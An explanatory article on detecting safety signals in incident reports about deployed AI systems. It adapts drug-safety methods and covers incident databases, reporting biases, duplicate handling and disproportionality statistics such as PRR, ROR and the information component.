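# Signal Detection and Follow-Up Triggers for Incidents in Deployed AI Systems

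## What a safety signal is

A safety signal is information that suggests a product may be causing harm and is strong enough to justify checking. The suspected link may be new, or a known one that seems to have changed, for instance because the harm has become more frequent or severe. The term comes from drug safety, where regulators and manufacturers have for decades collected reports of suspected side effects and searched them for patterns that clinical trials missed. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to deployed AI systems, meaning AI models and the products around them, in use outside testing. The work runs from collecting reports to deciding whether a suspicion warrants a formal study or investigation. It is harder for AI than for medicines because usage figures are usually missing and few organisations have a duty to report what goes wrong.

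### The TruDi reports

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Since the change, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which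 bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. For example, it is an incident if a surgeon cuts an artery because the system's screen showed the wrong position. An incident report is one account of such an event. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of a single incident, and some reports turn out to describe no incident at all. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found one missed event and no harm to patients, but it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

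A signal is a judgement about the reports taken together. The TruDi reports would count as a signal by most standards, because their number jumped after a known change to the product and most of the alleged injuries involve the same kind of error. Confirming a risk also requires establishing that the product causes the harm, and roughly how often. Nobody has publicly done so for TruDi. The US health department told Reuters that it does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA is trying to establish this.

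### Definitions in drug safety and in AI policy

The standard definition of a signal comes from *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings drug regulators and companies together. It defines a signal as information from any source, including observations and experiments, that suggests a new and potentially causal association between an intervention and an event, or a new aspect of a known association, and that someone judges likely enough "to justify verificatory action". In 2002, the World Health Organization had defined a signal as "reported information" on a possible causal link between a drug and an adverse event, and added that it usually takes more than one case report. CIOMS widened the definition because, by the end of that decade, safety information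 also came from electronic medical records, insurance claims and pooled trials.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) uses the same definition, which is also in EU law. Under the guideline, a new aspect can be a change in how often a known reaction occurs, in whom, for how long, how severely or with what outcome.

At the signal stage, causation is only a possibility, and how much evidence is enough for a signal is a matter of judgement. Sometimes a few cases are enough. One example in the CIOMS report is three or more cases of a reaction that almost never occurs in the general population. Other signals are statistical, as when a harm makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports (disproportionality).

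CIOMS allows three outcomes after a signal is followed up: verified, refuted or indeterminate. A verified signal corresponds to an "identified risk" and an indeterminate one to a "potential risk". A refuted signal becomes an ordinary observation again, though it may still deserve watching. The European Medicines Agency uses "refuted" to mean that a causal association cannot be established at that point in time, so a refuted signal does not prove safety.

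AI policy has so far put more effort into defining the events than the signals. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is any event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The harm must be of one of these kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
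- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. One report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, an AI tool for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled parts of the fetus, and mentioned no harm to any patient. If the allegation is true, and a wrong label could plausibly lead to a wrong diagnosis, the mislabeling is a hazard. The OECD's term includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as well as dangerous circumstances in which nothing has yet gone wrong.

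Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts "near harm" events as incidents, while the EU AI Act's narrower term "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has happened. The same event can therefore count as an incident in one collection but not in another. The paper also lists as unsolved whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

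### From detection to action

The European Medicines Agency divides the handling of a signal into stages, which other organisations follow with variations.

1. **Detection** is the search for signals, by reading individual reports, by statistical analysis or by both.
2. **Validation** is a first check of whether the evidence at hand supports a possible new link, or a new aspect of a known one, well enough to justify further analysis.
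3. **Prioritisation** picks out the signals that could matter most to patients or public health, and it continues throughout the process so that an urgent case does not wait its turn.
4. **Assessment** weighs all the available evidence on whether the product causes the harm.
5. **Action** follows from the assessment and can range from a new warning in the product information to withdrawal from the market.

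The EU procedure has one more step after validation. A national authority or an appointed expert has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should take up the signal. A signal that passes is called a "confirmed signal", but the agency states that confirmation does not imply a causal relationship.

### What a count of incidents measures

Most signals begin with a number that has gone up. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, both separate the same three factors behind such a number. Put as an equation:

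recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, which Mengesha and colleagues call "the opportunity for harm to occur". Its unit may be users, conversations, operations or miles driven. When people ask how dangerous a product is, they usually mean harm per unit of exposure. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident is reported and recorded.

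Suppose that a chatbot's use grows from 10 million to 40 million conversations a year while its developer halves the rate of harm, and that one incident in five reaches a database in both years:

In year 1, 10 million × 10 per million × 0.2 = 20 recorded. In year 2, 40 million × 5 per million × 0.2 = 40 recorded.

The count doubles although each conversation has become half as risky, so anyone who took the increase to mean that the product had become more dangerous per conversation would be wrong. The number of people harmed has also doubled, from 100 to 200, and a health authority may care about that more than about the rate. A change in reporting can mislead in the same way. If use and risk per conversation both stay constant and press coverage raises the reporting probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the count again rises from 20 to 40.

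For TruDi, reports rose from 8 to at least 100, an increase of at least 12.5 times. If each report is one incident, that rise could occur with no change in the danger per operation if there were five times as many operations as in the earlier period and each mishap were two and a half times as likely to be reported to the FDA. Neither figure is absurd for a young product that later drew lawsuits, but there is no evidence for either, since the Reuters account doesn't include the number of operations. That number, the denominator, would be more useful than another fifty reports for judging whether the danger per operation changed.

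The equation assumes that each reported incident has one record and that no records are false. The Medtronic reports suggest how far off these assumptions can be. The equation also uses a single reporting probability for all incidents, although a death is far more likely to reach a regulator or a newspaper than a less serious harm.

### From thalidomide to algorithmovigilance

Drug regulators faced these problems first. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe malformations in thousands of children before its withdrawal in the early 1960s. Several countries responded by setting up spontaneous reporting systems, through which doctors, and later patients, could report suspected side effects on their own initiative.

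Reporting systems are needed partly because trials before approval are too small to reliably detect rare harms. They seldom include more than about 3,000 people. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of 10,000, a trial of that size will contain 0.3 cases on average, and about three trials in four will contain none. Trials are also short, and their participants are healthier and less varied than the patients who later take the drug. CIOMS calls approval on this limited evidence a compromise between getting medicines to patients and learning everything about them beforehand. By 2010 large reporting systems were receiving several hundred thousand reports a year, too many for staff to read on paper. Statisticians had been developing ways to sift them since the late 1990s. CIOMS insists that these methods help find signals but do not provide evidence of causation. Its working group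 also excluded medical devices from its scope, because safety data on them differ too much from data on drugs. Software differs from drugs even more than devices do, which is a reason for caution in applying drug-safety methods to it.

Peter Embi, a physician and informatics researcher who then led the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, gave the name "algorithmovigilance" to the application of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety, to software. He and his colleagues spoke on the subject at a policy forum in 2019, and he set it out in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) gives his definition as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects of algorithms in health care. This follows the usual definition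 of pharmacovigilance almost phrase by phrase. Embi argued that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people around it, so a tool that helped patients in one hospital can harm patients in another.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) applies five practices from drug safety to AI: evaluation after approval, case reporting, standard vocabularies, causality assessment and publication of known adverse effects. Its case report for AI systems records the software version, the hardware, the data processing and the sequence of events before the error. To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor can stop the drug and see whether the reaction fades, or give the drug again and see whether the reaction returns. For an AI system, the paper proposes trying to reproduce the error and then removing components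 one at a time to find the one responsible.

According to a January 2026 column in the trade publication Clinical Leader, proposals for algorithmovigilance had largely remained conceptual. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article, extends the idea to complaints and user behaviour, and recommends setting alert thresholds and escalation routes before deployment. An alert threshold becomes a trigger when crossing it obliges someone to report, investigate or start a study.

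### Where AI systems differ from medicines

A drug keeps the same active substance for as long as it is on sale, so reports from different years concern the same thing. But a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the product's name or telling anyone. Reports from before and after the change then describe two different products, and pooling them can hide a dangerous version among safe ones. Acclarent announced its change, so anyone can compare the reports from before and after it. Balendran and colleagues noted in 2024 that regulators mostly approved "locked" medical AI systems, which do not change in use. This gives regulated medical AI some protection that general-purpose chatbots lack.

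Chatbots also have no fixed purpose. A medicine has approved uses and doses, which give an analyst a starting point even though doctors depart from them. People ask the same chatbot about homework, legal questions and suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues report that as of May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, yet consumers use general-purpose systems as health tools by default. The average rate of harm per conversation can therefore rise because more users bring up dangerous subjects, even if the model has not changed.

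An AI system can also answer the same question safely one day and harmfully the next, which makes trying to reproduce an error a weaker test. If a system fails once in 100 attempts, an investigator who repeats the question 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching the failure. But asking a chatbot the same question 300 times costs little and endangers nobody, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again may do harm. This advantage exists only if the developer has kept the old version of the system and the conversation that led up to the error.

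The hardest difference concerns harm that builds up slowly. In several of the suicides that made news between 2024 and 2026, the person had confided in a chatbot, often over thousands of messages. A reviewer might not see any single message in such an exchange as an incident. An analyst who counts harm per conversation may therefore find none, while one who follows users over months would find a pattern. What a monitoring system can detect thus depends partly on the exposure unit. Slow harms are also the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. A low count of slow harms is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

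## Collecting incident reports that can be counted

Analysts can count only recorded incidents, and public databases record a small fraction of the harm that AI systems cause. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through 80% of the incidents that reached it, about 26% would end up in the database, and at 50% per filter fewer than 2% would.

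Multiplying these six shares gives the reporting probability, which varies widely between kinds of harm. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral easily passes every filter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the operator eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

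### Databases that draw on news

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and anyone can submit a document to it. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most submissions are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit what they happen to come across in their reading.

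Human editors then decide whether a document describes an incident, using the criteria in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and the harm must be one that probably would not have occurred similarly without the AI system. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the database includes an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually excludes one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

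The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). That is about four reports per incident. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers on its home page had reached 1828. The number of incidents may be a little lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

The database's contents also depend on what its editors search for. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of these concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos there had prompted a search through older local news, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch included a TruDi case, an alleged stroke after an operation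 in May 2023, added three years after the event. Yet journalists use the raw totals as a trend. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 within ten months. Such figures combine changes in harm, use, press attention and the editors' effort.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of contributors and editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The OECD takes the groups with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event receives the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to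 write a summary and record the type of harm, the severity and the country. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles allege.

Automation makes this collection far larger. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the middle of the year. But more than a third of the mid-year total were hazards, which have to be removed before counting harmful events. Many hazards are only statements that something might go wrong. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of those reported warnings or advice. One reported Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction, and another reported a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes.

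The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that language models read the database's reports and classify some 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity. This makes the data much easier to search, but the tracker misses any incident that the database misses. An increase in the tracker is also not independent confirmation of the same increase in the database.

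### Reports that the law requires

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). US law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events, while patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and only a tiny fraction involve AI devices.

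Finding that part is laborious. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the standard vocabularies for medical devices have no code for AI. Its research team had to screen reports by hand because automated text analysis was too inaccurate. Other researchers start from the FDA's published list of AI-enabled devices and look for matching reports, so their analysis leaves out any device that is not on the list.

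MAUDE covers only medical devices, which excludes general-purpose chatbots even when people use them for medical advice. It also misses errors that show up only across many cases. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The tool greatly overestimates the risk, but no single healthy patient is evidence of an error, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of none. No one is required to file a report, either, when doctors find a tool useless and start to ignore it.

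### The fields a report needs

A report can be true and still be useless for counting. An analyst needs at least six pieces of information from each one.

| Field | What the analyst does with it | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Separates events before an update from those after it | The reporter knows only the product's name |
| Date of the event | Assigns the harm to the right period | The record shows a filing or publication date instead |
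| Harm | Groups similar events | One event causes several harms |
| Severity | Keeps minor complaints from hiding serious injuries | Reviewers rate the same event differently |
| Context | Shows the task, the setting and who was at risk | The account leaves out the place or the user's purpose |
| Reporter | Helps to judge reliability and to spot repeated reports | The reporter is anonymous or does not answer questions |

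The software version matters because updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. Chatbot users usually cannot see which version answered them, so this field has to come from the developer's logs. The editors of the AI Incident Database name the product or model where they can, but the standard fields they complete for each incident include neither a software version nor a severity rating.

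Analysts need a rule for dating incidents, because many sources are vague about when they happened. Editors of the AI Incident Database use the date of the event if they know it, then the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. The date an incident entered the database is a poor substitute for any of these. For example, an alleged wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in Maryland in June 2021 did not receive its incident number until 2026, so an analyst counting by date of entry would place it about five years too late.

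### Coding the reports

Most of the information an analyst wants is in the text of the reports, and someone has to code it, which means sorting it into categories. Normally two people code each report separately, using written definitions, then compare their results and settle the differences. Their rate of agreement before they settle the differences indicates how reliable the codes are.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded ten incidents and gave each one ten severity ratings, one for every type of harm. The MIT team measured their agreement with a weighted kappa:

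weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The weights grow with the square of the distance, so a three-step disagreement on the scale counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 for severity, so their weighted disagreement was 69% as large as chance would produce. They agreed more when they assigned incidents to the risk levels of the EU AI Act, scoring 0.56.

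The team then compared eight language models' codes with the two reviewers' final codes. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded human agreement on all five classification schemes. But the team had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, which inflates the result, and human agreement on severity was low.

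Language models can do much of the work of coding incident reports, but they do not make a vague scale precise. "The person died" or "the person was admitted to hospital" is easier to code consistently than a position on a severity scale. Models also differ in how consistently they apply a definition. When models coded the same incident three times, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, was consistent 69% of the time.

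### Duplicates and composite entries

A single incident can produce dozens of documents, such as the first news story, follow-ups in other outlets, a lawsuit and a settlement. The AI Incident Database attaches all of these to one incident number. It treats a separate event that closely matches a known incident in system, cause and harm as a variant of that incident, because editors could not keep up with indexing every such event in full. A count of incident numbers can therefore understate how often a failure recurs. To find duplicates, an analyst looks for entries that share a system and a place or date, then compares names, court case numbers and unusual details. Duplicates should be merged without deleting any documents, since a later one may supply the system version or date that the first one lacked.

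Even carefully edited records can be miscounted. Since October 2026, the editors' guide has explicitly allowed a record for a whole campaign, such as a wave of fraudulent videos, alongside records for individual events within it. This helps people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the records counts some harms twice.

The OECD monitor has a bigger problem with duplicates. Its software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries, and a language model decides whether any match. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Lawsuits and retrospectives often come months or years later. One entry dated 2 December 2026 is about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025.

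Composite entries cause a different kind of error. A composite entry describes a pattern or many events at once, as when a professional body issues a warning or a company publishes a statistic about its users. Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched the two databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts among US users.

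| Search result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases, involving four harms, remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite entries. Matches rose almost tenfold from 2024, from eight to 77, while cases rose from one to three. Duplicates and composite entries made up a larger share of the matches in 2025, when the subject was widely covered in the news.

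The AI Incident Database had far fewer duplicates, but composite entries distorted its counts even more. A language model estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The 12 matches for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests in which testers had drawn harmful answers out of chatbots, and three composite entries. One composite entry concerned an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another concerned an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote harm. These two entries raised the estimated total from two harmful conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, which, taken literally, is at least a 5,000-fold increase.

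After cleaning, both databases show a threefold rise, but there are too few cases to rule out chance. If such cases had been equally likely in both years, at least three of the four in the OECD monitor would have fallen in 2025 about 31% of the time, and at least six of the eight in the AI Incident Database about 14% of the time.

The composite entries still had value. OpenAI's statement is better evidence of how widespread the problem is than any handful of news stories, and Mengesha and colleagues used the company's figures for a separate estimate that runs into millions of conversations. But the statement cannot be counted alongside individual deaths. The paper also argues that, with so much harm unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable minimum. That is fair for showing that at least a certain number of people came to harm, but it does not help compare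 years, because the share of duplicates can change, as it did here.

### What device reports reveal about the AI

The law requires many of MAUDE's reports and the FDA prescribes their format, so they should be easier to count than news stories. Babic and colleagues tested this by linking AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to reports in MAUDE. Their dataset contains 823 devices and 943 reports.

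Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in laboratory cultures (319 reports), and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for home use (275). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, in which the four largest codes hold 82% of the reports. The reports are extremely concentrated by either figure. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 had any adverse event linked to them.

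The two products may have the most reports because they are used more heavily than the others or, as Babic and colleagues suggest, because their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting. Their high counts therefore don't show that they are the most dangerous. But the concentration of reports does distort comparisons. An analyst who compared a new heart scanner with "all other AI devices" in this dataset would mostly be comparing it with a microbe identifier and a glucose monitor.

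The reports also lack basic information, and more often than reports on devices in general do.

| Missing field | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper's counts for AI devices give 65%, not the 73% in the second row, but the gap remains wide. It is less clear that AI is the reason for the gap. Two products supplied nearly two-thirds of the reports, so the percentages may largely reflect how two companies fill in forms and whether their customers answer questions. In one report, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to help its staff troubleshoot the meter.

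Fields can mislead even when they are complete. Manufacturers labelled 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices, and labelled the remaining AI reports as injuries (84) or deaths (two). Both people who died had used the Dario monitor, but neither report connected the death to the device. One "injury" followed a false negative from HeartFlow's heart analysis, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake and not to its software. Many of the Dario malfunctions were user errors, such as testing with expired strips. WAVE, a hospital monitoring platform, would look like one of the safest products in the dataset because it had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff who should have received them.

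For AI safety, the most important question about any of these reports is whether the AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined this for 429 MAUDE reports on AI devices in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI and that 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The share with a possible AI contribution could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on what the unclear reports would have shown.

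Sebin and Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. In 82% of these events, the main problem was the data going into the device, for instance when a scan stopped halfway. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 events, or 9%. A single mammography system generated 69% of the reports, so these shares reflect that system more than medical AI as a whole. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7% of events, but 56% of them harmed a patient, compared with 13% of the device problems.

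Sebin and Sebin, who reviewed the evidence up to 2026, conclude that reports about AI devices rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by the hardware, data transfer, workflow or user. A count of these reports therefore covers problems with the whole product. That is enough to raise a signal about the product, but tracing a problem to the AI requires software versions, input data and logs, which the reports seldom contain.

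## Comparing shares of reports across AI systems

Even well-coded reports can't establish a rate of harm, because that requires usage figures, which AI developers seldom publish. Drug regulators have a similar problem. Their databases cover people who fell ill after taking a medicine, but not the far larger number who took it and stayed well. Statisticians therefore check whether a given harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, explain that reports on other drugs supply the baseline that usage figures would otherwise provide.

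### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a database holds 2,000 reports about chatbots. Of these, 200 are about Chatbot A, including 30 about self-harm. The other 1,800 are about other chatbots, including 90 about self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

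Self-harm makes up 15% of Chatbot A's reports and 5% of the others'. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (90 ÷ 1,800) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3.0

The calculation doesn't need usage figures because usage cancels out. If twice as many people used Chatbot A in the same way, it would have about 60 reports of self-harm and 340 of other harms, and the share would still be 15%. Reporting habits also cancel out, as long as they affect all of a product's harms equally. This helps with products like DarioHealth's glucose monitor, whose many FDA reports may be due to the manufacturer's diligence in reporting.

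A PRR cannot measure how dangerous a product is overall. A chatbot that caused three times as much of every kind of harm per conversation as its competitors would have the same shares of reports as they do, and so a PRR of 1 for each harm. The ratio can also rise when a product becomes safer. If Chatbot A's developer fixed a fault behind 100 of the 170 other reports, self-harm would make up 30 of the remaining 100, and the PRR would double to 6.0.

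Publicity about one harm in one product does not cancel out either. Suppose news of a lawsuit makes Chatbot A's users three times as likely to report self-harm but no more likely to report anything else. Without the news, 10 of 180 reports would have been about self-harm, giving a PRR of 1.1. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and a form of muscle breakdown, lists it among the weaknesses of voluntary reports.

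A PRR of 3.0 therefore doesn't mean that Chatbot A's users are three times as likely to harm themselves. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a separate term, "signal of disproportionate reporting", for a purely statistical result like this. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers, recommends the same term and warns against using such results to compare the safety of different drugs, which also applies to ranking chatbots by PRR.

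### Odds, expected counts and the information component

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds that a report is about self-harm are 30 to 170 for Chatbot A and 90 to 1,710 for the other chatbots.

ROR = (30 × 1,710) ÷ (170 × 90) = 3.35

Odds and shares are almost equal when a harm is rare, so the ROR is then close to the PRR. Its 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the result, comes from the four counts in the table:

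95% interval = exp(ln 3.35 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/170 + 1/90 + 1/1,710)) = about 2.2 to 5.2

The smallest count has the most effect on the width of the interval. Here 1/30 makes up about two-thirds of the sum under the square root, so another thousand reports on other chatbots would hardly narrow the interval.

An advantage of the ROR is that analysts can adjust it for differences between groups of reports. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 drugs and diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. It found a raised ROR for 47 of the drugs, but for only 38 after adjusting for age, sex, country, reporting period, type of reporter and several other features of the reports. Analysts could adjust the ROR for AI systems in the same way, for example for the user's age if the reports recorded it.

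Other measures start from an expected count. Chatbot A has a tenth of all reports, so if self-harm were unrelated to the product, Chatbot A should have about a tenth of the 120 self-harm reports:

expected count = 200 × 120 ÷ 2,000 = 12

The observed count of 30 is 2.5 times the expected count. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes Chatbot A's own reports, which raise the average.

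The chi-squared statistic tests whether chance could explain the difference. Each of the four cells in the table differs from its expected count by 18, so:

chi-squared = 18²/12 + 18²/188 + 18²/108 + 18²/1,692 = about 32

If product and harm were unrelated, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Some analysts apply Yates's correction, a small subtraction that lowers the result here to about 30.

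The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. An IC of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many.

IC = log₂((30 + 0.5) ÷ (12 + 0.5)) = about 1.29

The lower limit of the information component's 95% interval (IC025) is about 0.7 here, which corresponds to roughly 1.6 times the expected count. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts is a simple form of shrinkage.

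### Shrinkage

A ratio based on very few reports is unreliable, however large it is. *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dame, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares one report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. The ratio is 1,000 in both cases, but chance could plausibly explain only the first. In a table of 10,000 pairs of products and harms, each with an expected count of 0.001, about ten pairs would receive a report by chance, and each would have a ratio of at least 1,000.

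Shrinkage pulls the unreliable ratio towards 1 and leaves well-supported ratios closer to where they were. The usual method has four steps.

1. Calculate the expected count E for each pair of product and harm.
2. Treat the observed count N as a random draw whose average is E multiplied by the pair's true ratio. The draw follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.
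3. Describe which true ratios are plausible before looking at the pair's own count. This description, called the prior, is usually a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers that two parameters (shape and rate) define.
4. Combine the prior with the count. The new estimate of the true ratio is (N + shape) ÷ (E + rate).

Tan and colleagues give an example in which both parameters are 0.5. The prior then has the same effect as adding half a report to the observed count and half to the expected count. With one report observed and 0.01 expected, the ratio drops from 100 to 2.94. Chatbot A's ratio drops only from 2.5 to 2.44.

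Two groups introduced Bayesian shrinkage to drug safety in the late 1990s. The World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects then held nearly two million reports and was growing by about 35,000 a quarter, which made searching it a daunting task for its panel of experts. In 1998, Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, proposed the IC as an aid. Their method estimates the probability that a report mentions the product, that it mentions the harm, and that it mentions both:

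IC = log₂(P(both) ÷ (P(product) × P(harm)))

If product and harm are unrelated, the IC is 0. The prior assumes this, so it takes many reports to move the IC far from 0. For Chatbot A, the original formula is equivalent to adding one report to both the observed and expected counts, and gives an IC of about 1.24. The version Li and colleagues used adds half a report to each count instead, and gives 1.29.

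William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) analyzes an even sparser table, that of the FDA's drug reports, which has millions of cells, most of them containing 0 or 1. His gamma-Poisson model uses a mixture of two gamma distributions as the prior. Typically one covers the many pairs with unremarkable ratios and the other covers the few with high ones. The model's five parameters are the two shapes, the two rates and the mixing proportion. DuMouchel searches numerically for the values that make the counts in the whole table most probable, so the data determine the strength of the shrinkage.

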